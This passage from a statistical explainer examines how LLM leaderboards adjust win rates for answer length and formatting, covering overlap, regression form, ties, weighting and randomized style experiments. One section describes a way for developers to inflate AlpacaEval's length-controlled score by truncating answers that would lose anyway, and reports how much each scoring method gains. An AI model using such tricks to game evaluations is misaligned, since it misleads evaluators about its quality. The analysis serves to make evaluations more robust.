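That agreement is stronger evidence for the judge than for the matching. Answers of 20 and 190 words fall in the same band. In the human ratings, GPT-4's concise answers won only 29.6% of these comparisons, even though GPT-4 also wrote the references. The references may have contained more information at the same length, or they may have been longer within the band. Terse and verbose models are also compared with different references, so their win rates do not show how they compare at the same length.

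### One length coefficient for every pair

Arena's regression uses one length coefficient for all pairs of models, so other models' battles can be used to estimate it for A and B. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that in causal inference, if an effect is the same for everyone, an analyst can estimate it in groups with good overlap and apply it to groups without any. Using one coefficient for length likewise assumes that length has the same effect for every pair.

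Under this assumption, the margins no longer provide the warning they did in the table. When thousands of other battles fix the length coefficient, 1,000 battles between A and B give a margin of about ±22 points in all four rows, including the last, where the votes between A and B contain no information about the effect of length. If extra length in their battles were worth 0.10 per standard deviation instead of 0.30, A would lead by 23 points at equal length. The leaderboard would still put B ahead by 12, so the true gap would lie well outside the margin.

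The borrowed coefficient can also change with the pool of votes. In Huang and colleagues' arena, the length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second. The intervals overlap, so chance may explain much of the change. But for a model whose answers are 1 standard deviation longer than a rival's, the adjustment would rise from 29 to 68 points even if neither model changed.

A separate coefficient for each model would make missing overlap visible again, but it would require more votes. If A's extra length varied by only 0.2 standard deviations around its average of 1, A and B would need about 26,000 battles to match the precision of 1,000 battles at equal length. Battles with other opponents help, because a verbose model needs only some opponents that are equally wordy.

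### Matching on several features at once

Two answers in a battle have equal style on Arena's four original features only if they match on all four. If 30% of battles matched on each feature and the matches were independent, fewer than 1% would match on all four. The true share should be higher because a battle that matches on length is more likely to match on the other features.

Length, bold type and lists tend to occur together in the French votes, so long answers without formatting are likely to be scarce. A model that writes such answers is adjusted by adding separate coefficients for length and formatting, even though the regression estimated those coefficients largely from answers in which the two varied together. Battles that match on all the formatting features may also be mostly ones where neither answer has any formatting, so they would poorly represent the prompts on which formatting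 matters.

Adding features to capture unmeasured style makes overlap harder to achieve. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a general tension between overlap and the assumption of no hidden confounding. More variables make hidden confounding less plausible, but they also make it easier to predict who received which treatment, which here means which model wrote an answer.

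D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit on how different two groups can be if overlap holds. Suppose two models contribute equal numbers of answers, and that no combination of style features ever makes either model less than 10% likely to be the author. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the models across *p* features can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.1\times0.9}-4}\Big/\sqrt{p}\approx\frac{2.67}{\sqrt p}$$

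The limit is 1.33 standard deviations for four features and 0.74 for the thirteen used in the French study. Correlated features allow larger gaps because they add less new information about the author. Two models can satisfy the limit and still lack overlap.

The extreme case is controlling for the entire answer. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) notes that adjusting for all of a text destroys overlap when the goal is to estimate the effect of one of its attributes. Fixing every word also fixes the text's length and tone. According to *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), redundant text variables can cause the same failure even when the underlying process has enough overlap. An arena operator might therefore do better to control for a few well-chosen features than for a numerical representation of the whole answer, which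 could easily reveal the model's identity.

### Checking a leaderboard for overlap

The most direct check is to plot the style differences for each pair of models and count the battles where they are near zero, first for each feature and then for all features together. The operator has to decide how wide a window around zero to use. With a window of 0.25 standard deviations and a length coefficient of 0.30, a length advantage can still add as much as 13 points, so it helps to keep length in the regression when analysing the battles inside the window.

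A classifier can check all the features at once. The operator gives it the style measurements of two answers in random order and has it predict which one A wrote. In the even split, the best classifier is right 75% of the time, because the measurements don't help in half of the battles. In the arena where A's answer is always longer, it is right every time. D'Amour and colleagues give a result that uses this accuracy to limit the share of usable battles, meaning those in which each answer has at least a 10% chance of being A's, given the style measurements. That share cannot exceed the error rate divided by 0.10, so at 98% accuracy, at most 20% of the battles are usable.

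The number of matched battles can overstate the evidence if they come from an unusual mix of prompts. Suppose that half of an arena's prompts ask for advice, but only 20 of the 200 matched battles do. The operator can give those 20 battles more weight to restore the original mix. With *w* for the weights, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

which comes to 72 here. A rating based on these 200 battles would be about as precise as one based on 72 equally weighted battles, and it would rely on only 20 battles to represent half of the prompts.

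The operator can then refit the Bradley-Terry model on the matched battles and compare the result with the full style-controlled ranking. Even if A and B have no matched battles with each other, the regression can compare them through a third model that has matched battles with both, provided that differences in strength add up along the chain.

A large disagreement between the two rankings would suggest that the shared coefficient does not suit some models, or that the matched prompts differ from the rest. D'Amour and colleagues warn that discarding data like this generally changes which effect is estimated, unless the effect is the same for everyone. Agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because matching does not correct for the quality slope and the matched battles may still contain A's weaker answers.

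If no chain of matched battles connects two models, the refit cannot compare them. The full regression will still produce a style-controlled gap for them, which a leaderboard could mark as an extrapolation.

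## How much does the ranking depend on the form of the regression?

Two operators with the same votes and the same list of style features can publish different rankings if they put the features into the regression in different forms. Some choices multiply every gap between models by roughly the same number, which changes the ratings but not the order. Others lower one model's rating more than another's and can change which model ranks first.

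### The scale of a style feature

Dividing a feature by its standard deviation does not change the ranking, unless the regression penalises large coefficients. The coefficient is multiplied by the same number, so its product with the feature, which the regression subtracts, stays the same. A nonlinear transformation of the feature can change the ranking, because it changes which pairs of answers count as far apart.

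Four scales for length are in use. Zilinskas and colleagues use the difference in tokens, and LMSYS divides that difference by the sum of the two lengths. AlpacaEval divides the difference by its standard deviation and then applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for ranking models from AI judges' verdicts, uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. The table compares the four scales on the same pairs of answers, assuming a standard deviation of 500 tokens for the AlpacaEval scale.

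| Tokens in the two answers | Plain difference | AlpacaEval's tanh | Difference over sum | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 800 and 400 | 400 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 and 500 | 1,500 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.39 |

The last two columns are closely related, since

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

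LMSYS's scale is the log ratio compressed to stay between −1 and 1. The uncompressed log ratio has the advantage that its values for model A against B and for B against C add up exactly to its value for A against C. On LMSYS's scale, they add up only approximately.

The order of models can depend on whether the regression uses the plain difference in length or the difference divided by the sum. Suppose that models C and D face an opponent that writes 800 tokens on half of the prompts and 40 on the other half. C writes 1,200 and 60 tokens, and D writes 1,000 and 120. C's answers are longer than the opponent's by 210 tokens on average and D's by 140, so a regression on plain differences subtracts more points from C. But the difference divided by the sum averages 0.20 for C and 0.31 for D, so LMSYS's regression, which uses that measure, subtracts more from D. If C and D had close raw ratings,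 the choice of scale would determine which ranked higher.

For Markdown the scales differ even more. If one answer has no bold phrases, the difference divided by the sum is 1 whether the other has one or twenty. LMSYS's bold feature therefore largely measures whether only one of the answers uses bold, while the French feature measures how much more of it one answer has. On the LMSYS scale, a model that puts one header in every answer loses nearly as much as a model that puts in ten, at least against opponents that use none.

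Some evidence suggests that plain differences fit poorly at the extremes. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning when Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences, and 22.3% when they capped the differences at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Capping reduces the standard deviation, so the effect of one standard deviation should have fallen if each extra bold phrase had the same effect. It rose, which suggests that the fortieth bold phrase adds much less than the fourth.

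### AlpacaEval's regression

Dubois and colleagues chose the tanh for a similar reason: they expected strong diminishing returns to extra length. Their regression differs from Arena's in other ways too. For an instruction *x*, an evaluated model *m* and the baseline *b*, with answers of length ℓ, it is

$$\ln\frac{P(m\text{ beats }b)}{1-P(m\text{ beats }b)}=\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\operatorname{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x$$

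The θs are strengths, like the βs in an arena. The coefficient φ plays the same role as γ, but each model has its own φ. *d*<sub>x</sub> is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψs measure how strongly each model's chances depend on that difficulty. Including the difficulty makes the other estimates more precise.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all the instructions:

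$$100\times\operatorname{mean}_x\,\operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\big)$$

Under this formula, as with an ordinary win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 70% into 30%. Any style term that changes sign when the answers are swapped would preserve both properties.

The regression is fitted in two steps. The first step estimates the difficulty of each instruction jointly over all models. The second holds those difficulties fixed and estimates θ, φ and ψ for one model at a time, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. In an arena with shared style coefficients, votes on a new model can change the coefficients and therefore every model's rating.

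Separate length coefficients make the score easier to manipulate. A developer could truncate every answer that was going to lose anyway, and the fit would then give the model a very large φ and attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a weak penalty on the size of φ, so that the fit attributes bad results to a low θ as far as possible and only the remainder to length.

In the truncation test described earlier, the attack still gained 8.5 percentage points over the raw win rate despite the penalty. It gained 40.8 points under the length-balanced win rate, which averages a model's win rates when its answers are longer and when they are shorter than the baseline's. This was presumably because the few long answers left after truncation were nearly all winners and counted for half of the score. The attack gained only 3.6 points under a third method, which divides the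 raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had no perceptible effect on honest entries. A stronger penalty would affect them, because any reduction in the length coefficient leaves some of the length effect in the model's rating. In the running example, a penalty that shrank γ by a tenth would leave A with 5 of the 52 points that length control is supposed to remove. Arena instead gets some protection from its shared coefficient, because one developer's truncated answers can hardly change a slope estimated from everyone's battles.

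### One slope for every battle

A shared slope requires style to have the same effect on votes everywhere. Its effect was different in search, so Arena returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025. Fitting coefficients to search votes alone would have allowed for a different slope, but this would have worked only if length and Markdown were still the right features for answers full of citations. Huang and colleagues exclude search battles from their chat ratings because search answers have their own style.

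Differences in slope do not always harm the ratings. Let *t* stand for a kind of prompt, with its own slope γ<sub>t</sub> and its own average length gap Δs<sub>t</sub> between A and B. If the shared coefficient is the average of the γ<sub>t</sub>, the style left in A's lead after the adjustment is

$$\overline{\gamma_t\,\Delta s_t}-\bar\gamma\;\overline{\Delta s_t}=\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma_t,\Delta s_t)$$

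The error is zero if A is equally wordy on every kind of prompt, however much the slopes vary. It matters when A is wordier on the prompts where length does more to raise the chance of winning.

In the running example, suppose that one standard deviation of length has an effect of 0.50 on half of the prompts and 0.10 on the rest, for an average of 0.30. If A's answers are 1 standard deviation longer than B's on both halves, A gains 0.30 from length, and style control correctly puts B ahead by 12 points. If they are 1.5 standard deviations longer where the effect is larger and 0.5 longer where it is smaller, A gains 0.40, and B should lead by 30 points. If those gaps are reversed, A gains only 0.20 and should lead by 5 points. The average gap and the fitted coefficient are the same in all three cases, so the leaderboard would show B ahead by 12 points each time.

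The clearest evidence of varying slopes in the French votes comes from comparing battles in which the user had sent one message with those in which the user had sent several. The first group makes up 88.7% of the battles. The table gives the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of each feature, first from the regression on formatting alone and then, where available, from the one that also includes length and language.

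| Feature | One message | Several messages | One message, all features | Several messages, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% | – | – |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% | – | – |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% | – | – |
| Length | – | – | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.2% | +13.7% |

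For a model that uses 1 standard deviation more bold than its rival, the formatting regression would subtract 46 points in the short conversations and 12 in the longer ones. The differences between short and longer conversations are still statistically significant for bold and headers after a correction for the number of tests, but not for length and vocabulary. The table does not show that people care less about bold type as they read more, because users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have a different kind of question. The reason hardly matters for the leaderboard, because a single slope shared by short and longer conversations fits poorly either way.

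A change in the mix of battles can also move style-controlled ratings. In May 2026, Arena began counting battles that start in the middle of a direct chat. These battles include earlier turns of conversation and tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and coding. If Arena's users behave like the French users, a growing share of these battles would lower the pooled coefficient on bold and raise the ratings of models that use heavy formatting, even if no one's preferences changed.

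Differences by subject look large but are less certain. The bold coefficient ran from +15.0% on education to +63.7% on politics and government, or from 24 to 86 points. The estimate was positive in all fourteen subjects, but the smaller ones have wide intervals, so the exact order means little. By task, the oddest case is code blocks. Besides the 13% higher odds on coding prompts mentioned earlier, they went with 17% higher odds on requests for lists or tables and 23% on translations, yet their pooled effect was indistinguishable from zero. A style-controlled rating based on the pooled figure removes next to nothing for code blocks. A model that uses many of them on coding prompts keeps about 21 points per standard deviation there. (Many people would say it should, because a code block is useful to someone who wants to copy the code.)

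Some of the variation comes from the choice of scale. One standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among battles with shorter answers, but only 6.3% among those with longer answers. In log-odds, the first effect is about six times the second. But the French study measures length differences in tokens, and a hundred extra tokens are a much bigger change to a short answer. The typical answer has about 380 tokens in the shorter half of the data and 1,138 in the longer half, so if voters respond to proportional differences, the ratio should be about three. That would explain much of the gap without any change in voters' tastes. The rest may be a real difference, because very short answers are more likely to be incomplete, and quality would then rise faster with length. Vocabulary variety showed the opposite pattern, with 4.5% higher odds among shorter answers and 16.5%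 among longer ones.

Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether formatting features interact, for example whether bold counts for more in an answer that already has headers. They added the products of all ten pairs of formatting features. None of the ten was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the five original effects moved by at most one percentage point. A test of all ten together was highly significant, but with 137,113 battles even tiny effects are. They kept the additive model but cautioned that the check could have missed particular combinations, because many of these features are rare and tend to occur together. The stability of the main effects is reassuring. Their other argument, that the extra terms did not improve predictions of who won, is weaker, because adding length and language hardly improved predictions in the same data either, yet still moved some models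 by dozens of places in the ranking.

Balancing a feature by design can make the ranking less sensitive to the slope fitted to it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* balanced the positions of its items, and fitting separate position effects moved nine in ten scores by no more than 5% of the scores' spread. The items had almost the same average position, so a wrong slope could change their scores very little. Arenas can balance position in the same way, but not answer length, which depends on the models.

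### Adding a predictor stretches the ratings

Logistic regression has a peculiarity that ordinary linear regression lacks. When an analyst adds a variable that helps to predict the vote but is unrelated to the variables already in the regression, the other coefficients grow. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. (A variable that overlaps with the others can shrink their coefficients instead, as length and language did with bold.)

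Suppose one model is stronger than another by 0.50 in log-odds, or 87 points, whenever their styles are the same. In half of their battles, style adds 0.5 to the stronger model's log-odds, and in the other half it subtracts 0.5. The stronger model wins 73.1% of the first half (log-odds of 1.0) and 50% of the second (log-odds of 0), for an overall rate of 61.6%, or 0.47 in log-odds. A regression without the style term therefore gives a gap of 82 points, and adding the term raises it by about 5, even though style favours neither model on average.

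Both figures are correct. The 0.47 describes how often the stronger model wins overall, and the 0.50 describes how often it wins at equal style, which is 62.2%. The gap shrinks because the win-rate curve flattens towards the top. A shift of 0.5 in the stronger model's favour raises its win rate by less than 11 percentage points, while the same shift against it lowers its win rate by more than 12.

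Liu and colleagues derive the size of the effect for AI judges that favour the answer displayed first. When each pair of answers appears equally often in both orders, leaving a position effect of ±*b* out of the regression multiplies the slope on quality, near equal quality, by

$$1-\tanh^2(b/2)$$

The algebra is the same for a balanced style term. The factor is 0.94 for *b* = 0.5, which gives the 0.47 above, and 0.36 for a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. The formula fitted their data well, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted shrinkage across 15 judges.

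Few style effects in an arena are nearly as strong. If length moved the log-odds by ±0.249, LMSYS's figure for one standard deviation, adding length to the regression would widen the gaps between models by about 1.5%, or 3 points for two models 200 points apart. That is much less than the 52 points A loses under length control.

The stretch mostly rescales the ratings, but not perfectly. With *b* at 0.5, a true gap of 400 points shrinks to 383, or by 4% rather than 6%. The stretch can also swap two closely ranked models if one has a more variable style. Suppose that C beats a common opponent by 0.50 at equal style, and style adds or subtracts 0.5 at random. D beats the same opponent by 0.48 and always matches its style. On raw ratings, C's lead over the opponent shrinks to 0.47, so D ranks above C by a point or two. Style control puts C ahead again, although neither model had gained anything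 from style on average.

The shrinkage matters more when it differs between judges. Liu and colleagues multiply the quality gap by a separate sensitivity for each judge. One judge chose the first answer in more than 99% of the pairs it saw in both orders, so it appeared almost insensitive to quality. On MT-Bench, claude-v1 ranked first without a position term in the model, but GPT-4 ranked first with one, as it did in human votes. Non-collapsibility may not fully explain this change, because uneven display orders would add ordinary confounding. In a calculation with a position effect of 1, where the better answer came first only 40% of the time, leaving out position reduced the estimated sensitivity to 0.53 of its true value. With balanced orders, the formula gives 0.79.

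AlpacaEval largely avoids this problem by reporting average win probabilities instead of log-odds. Leaderboards that publish Bradley-Terry ratings can't avoid it, so a small part of a model's rating change after style control always comes from stretching of the rating scale. For the same reason, a 100-point gap on a site with erratic voters may reflect a bigger difference in quality than the same gap on a site with more consistent voters.

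### Ties

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that 20.4% of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes were ties. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so analysts either count each one as half a win for both sides or drop it, as Zilinskas and colleagues do.

Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter declares a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold η, so the log-odds that *i* wins, as against losing or tying, are β<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>j</sub> − η. In Davidson's model, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions

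$$e^{\beta_i}\;:\;e^{\beta_j}\;:\;\nu\,e^{(\beta_i+\beta_j)/2}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. Both make ties more likely between models of similar strength.

If one model wins 48% of its battles against another, ties 20% and loses 32%, counting ties as half-wins gives it a win rate of 58% and a lead of 56 points. The Rao-Kupper model gives a lead of 59 points. Dropping the ties gives a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Davidson's model, fitted to this pair alone, also gives 70, because its ratio of wins to losses does not depend on ν. If every pair tied equally often, switching methods would mostly rescale the ratings. The style coefficients would shrink or grow along with the strengths, and B would still lead A after style control.

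Some pairs of models tie more often than others, so the ranking can depend on whether ties are dropped or counted as half-wins. Suppose that against the same opponent C wins 45%, ties 25% and loses 30%, while D wins 55%, ties 6% and loses 39%. C is ahead if ties are dropped (60% to 58.5%), but D is ahead if they count as half-wins (58% to 57.5%). Style could cause such differences in tie rates. If voters are more likely to call a tie when two answers look alike, counting ties as half-wins would shrink the gaps between models most in the battles where their styles are closest.

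Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of these models on the Arena votes, none with style features. Using a single tie parameter for all pairs fitted poorly, with errors above 10% on ties, and letting the parameter vary by pair cut those errors by two orders of magnitude. This changed the rankings little at the top and more among the weaker language models. The rankings differed most depending on whether the regression divided each gap in strength by a number specific to the pair, which lets the same gap predict a clear win in one pair and an uncertain result in another. Style may also affect this divisor. If the relative length of two language models' answers varied widely from prompt to prompt, their results would be less predictable, and a regression without style features could fit that with a large divisor.

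### The weight of each battle

If the regression has the right form, the weights on the battles affect only its precision, and any reasonable weighting approaches the same answer as votes accumulate. If the form is wrong, no single set of coefficients fits every battle, and the regression returns the set with the smallest average error, which depends on how the battles are weighted. More votes then make the result more stable but no closer to the truth for A and B.

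Suppose that battles between popular models make up 80% of an arena's votes and have a length slope of 0.10, and that the other battles have a slope of 0.50. If length varies by a similar amount in both groups, the shared coefficient is about 0.18 when every vote has equal weight and about 0.30 when the operator gives the two groups equal weight. If A's raw lead is 40 points in both cases, length control leaves A ahead by 9 points under the first weighting and B ahead by 12 under the second. The voters and answers are the same in both cases, and the operator may have chosen the weights for a reason unrelated to style.

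Arena was already reweighting battles in 2024. In July 2025 it adopted an improved scheme that weights battles inversely to how often they appear, so that the ratings represent all models equally even though new and retired models have fewer votes. Arena accepted wider confidence intervals, and therefore more tied ranks. Its announcement did not discuss style, but with a shared slope the new weights also change which voters' style preferences the coefficients reflect. An operator can measure this effect by fitting the regression with and without the weights. A large change in γ would suggest that one slope does not fit all battles.

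### Regressions that assume less

When the form of the regression is in doubt, the obvious remedy is to estimate it from the data. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do this for the relation between prompts and votes in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They argue that ratings can be biased when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, for instance when preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

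One method first estimates the probability that voters prefer one model to another on a given prompt. Any machine-learning program, or even an AI judge, can make this estimate. The operator then chooses a formula that turns the probabilities into scores. The Borda score is a model's average chance of beating the others. A second score is the share of time a user would spend with the model if they kept switching between models according to these preferences. A third option is to use the Bradley-Terry strengths that come closest to the estimated log-odds.

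Using the predictions directly in the formula would carry their errors into the ranking. Frauen and colleagues correct for this by comparing predicted with recorded votes, taking into account how likely each pair was to receive a vote. This gives valid confidence intervals even with a complicated predictor, provided every pair has some chance of a vote on every kind of prompt.

As presented, the method conditions on the prompt but not on the style of the answers, so it yields a flexible version of the raw rating. (The paper cites Li and Li (2025) and Spokoiny (2025) for covariate-adjusted or semiparametric versions of Bradley-Terry, which keep its strengths.) To control for style, an operator would have to predict the vote from the prompt, the two models and the styles of both answers, then set the style difference to zero and average over prompts. The operator would no longer need to choose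 a scale or assume a common slope. Reporting Borda scores would also avoid most of the stretching that comes with log-odds.

Fitting a separate length curve for each pair of models would take a great many votes. The 116 models in the French study form 6,670 pairs, so its 137,113 battles come to about 21 per pair, which is too few without sharing some information between pairs. A more modest regression keeps the Bradley-Terry strengths but replaces the straight line for length with steps, using one coefficient for each band of length difference, along with separate coefficients for broad kinds of prompt. This would show diminishing returns, or a range around equal length where differences have no effect, as long as some battles fall in the relevant bands (the overlap condition). But even a perfectly fitted curve of votes against length would include the effect of whatever content comes with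 the length.

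## What do tests that change the style on purpose show?

An experimenter can separate the effect of style from that of content by assigning each answer's style at random. If a coin toss decides whether voters see an answer with or without its bold type, the bold versions will be no more accurate or friendly than the plain ones, except by chance. Any difference in win rates that persists over many votes is then the effect of the bold type. In ordinary votes, the fitted coefficient is γ + δ + κρ, where δ is the quality slope and κρ comes from unmeasured style that accompanies the measured style. Random assignment makes δ and ρ zero, which leaves γ.

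### Putting an experimental coefficient into the ratings

An operator with such an estimate, γ\*, can put it into the rating model as a fixed number:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{1-P(i\text{ beats }j)}=\beta_i-\beta_j+\gamma^{*}z$$

The regression then estimates only the strengths. A term with a fixed coefficient is called an offset in statistical software. The style feature *z* must be on the same scale in the experiment and in the ratings, so an effect measured per hundred words would need converting first.

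In the running example, the length coefficient of 0.30 estimated from the votes turns A's raw lead of 40 points into a lead of 12 for B. If an experiment found that the effect of length itself was only 0.15, the operator would fix the coefficient at that value, and A would stay ahead by about 14. The order of the models reverses at a coefficient of 0.23, so an experiment can settle the order by showing whether the effect is above or below 0.23.

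A fixed coefficient also helps where overlap is missing. With γ fixed, the votes would determine the rating gap between A and B even if A's answer were longer by the same amount in every battle. The operator still has to assume that the effect measured in the experiment applies to A's and B's answers.

Subtracting the experimental length effect leaves other kinds of style in the rating. Suppose a standard deviation of warmth is worth 0.2, a model's answers become warmer by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length, and A leads in warmth by 0.4 standard deviations. The votes again give a length coefficient of 0.30, with 0.22 from length and 0.08 from warmth. Subtracting 0.30 happens to remove both of A's advantages and puts B ahead by 12 points, which is the correct gap at equal length and equal warmth. Subtracting the experimental 0.22 leaves A ahead by 2 points, which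 is the correct gap at equal length alone. An operator who also wants the gap at equal warmth needs an experiment on warmth.

### Asking models to be brief or detailed

The easiest way to change the length of an answer is to ask the model for a longer or shorter one. Dubois and colleagues told six models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as they could without omitting necessary information, and compared these answers with the models' ordinary ones. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent, before and after length control.

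| Model | Concise (raw → controlled) | Ordinary (raw → controlled) | Detailed (raw → controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
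| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Across the three prompts, the baseline model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and length control narrowed that to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues also report that a normalised measure of the spread fell from 25% to 10%.

The improvement varies much more between models than those figures suggest. After control, Mixtral's win rate hardly moved, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still ranged over 12.2 percentage points, compared with 13.8 before. This is partly because control raises low win rates, and a given change in log-odds covers more percentage points nearer to 50%. In log-odds, control removed 78% of the range for GPT-4 Turbo, about 42% for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and none for Alpaca. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 did as well as the older GPT-4 did without special instructions, but it trailed by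 5 points when neither model had them.

If the instructions had changed only length, a perfect correction would give each model the same win rate under all three instructions. But a model that tries to be brief may also leave out examples, caveats or working, which should lower its controlled win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's drop from 50% to 41.9% could therefore mean that the correction was incomplete or that the answers were worse. Mixtral's steady win rate is also ambiguous, because the regression may have removed the effect of lost content along with the effect of length.

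*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tried something similar with a model trained to obey word limits. The researchers added limits to the prompts in a preference dataset and reversed the preference when only the preferred answer exceeded the limit. After training on the original and altered data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded the limit on 3.1% of AlpacaEval's prompts, compared with 49.3% for a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

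They then tightened the limits in steps, down to a tenth of the original, and the model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%. At its best length, this small model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model. A six-point gain on that leaderboard would have moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 past at least four other models in the results that Dubois and colleagues published.

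*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* concludes that developers can still manipulate the controlled score through length. This conflicts less with AlpacaEval's own test than it seems to, because a move from 23% to 29% is 0.31 in log-odds, and the movement that remained for GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval's test was 0.39. It is also unclear how much of the movement is a failure of the correction. At a tenth of the original limits, nearly every answer had to be under 50 words, which is too short for most questions that call for a full answer. Neither test changes length alone, so neither can be used to estimate γ\*.

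### Planting errors in the answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had a model produce answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

Wu and Aji planted the errors, so they knew which answers were wrong without inferring it from the votes. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that raters can prefer an inaccurate answer. It is weaker evidence about length, because an answer that is too short has also lost content. A reader could sensibly prefer three good paragraphs with one wrong date to a single correct sentence.

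For style control, the finding matters mainly for the quality slope, δ. If arena voters also penalize errors lightly, δ depends more on how complete an answer is than on how accurate it is. Completeness is the part of quality most likely to grow with length, so a positive δ would then be more plausible, even though longer answers to factual questions are often wrong.

Wu and Aji proposed rating each aspect of an answer separately instead of asking for one overall preference. This did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations, so an arena that added an accuracy question to its voting page might learn little from it.

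### Making the weaker answer the longer one

The most informative recent experiment is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer, following instructions to make it intermediate, good or excellent in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. The lawyers chose the answer written to the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons.

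The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of those comparisons, so style control could barely separate the effect of length from that of quality. The researchers had to create cases in which the better answer was shorter.

For 300 of the comparisons, they kept the excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the pairs again. The table shows how often they chose the excellent answer.

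| Excellent answer against | Comparisons | Weaker answer shorter | Weaker answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues split the result into two parts by assuming that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the part that goes with length and *Q* is the rest, the win rate is 0.5 + *Q* + *L* before the change and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* after it. *L* is then 13.3 percentage points and *Q* is 7.0, so about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage went with length. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 43% to 94%. On a Bradley-Terry scale, the same split gives about 97 points for being the longer answer and 53 for everything else.

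These figures do not isolate the effect of length. The longer versions were new texts, and Yang and colleagues note that they may have contained more useful analysis than the ones they replaced. The lawyers had also seen the excellent answers before. The experiment does show that experienced professionals can change their choice when the weaker answer becomes the longer one, and nobody could have learned this from the original votes.

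In the original votes, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest differences in length (3 to 337 words) and in 65.7% of those with the largest (962 words or more). The size of the difference therefore seemed to matter little, although reversing which answer was longer mattered a great deal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. If arena voters do the same, a regression that multiplies a coefficient by the length difference subtracts too many points from very wordy models and too few from slightly wordy ones.

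### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

Some tests with AI judges come closer to holding content fixed, such as the earlier ones that pasted an answer three times or padded it with filler. But few models write that way, and a coefficient measured on obvious padding would be little help in estimating the effect of the ordinary difference between a terse model and a wordy one. AI judges may also weigh style differently from people, so an arena that ranks models by human votes would have to measure its coefficient on human voters. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences do not correlate with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

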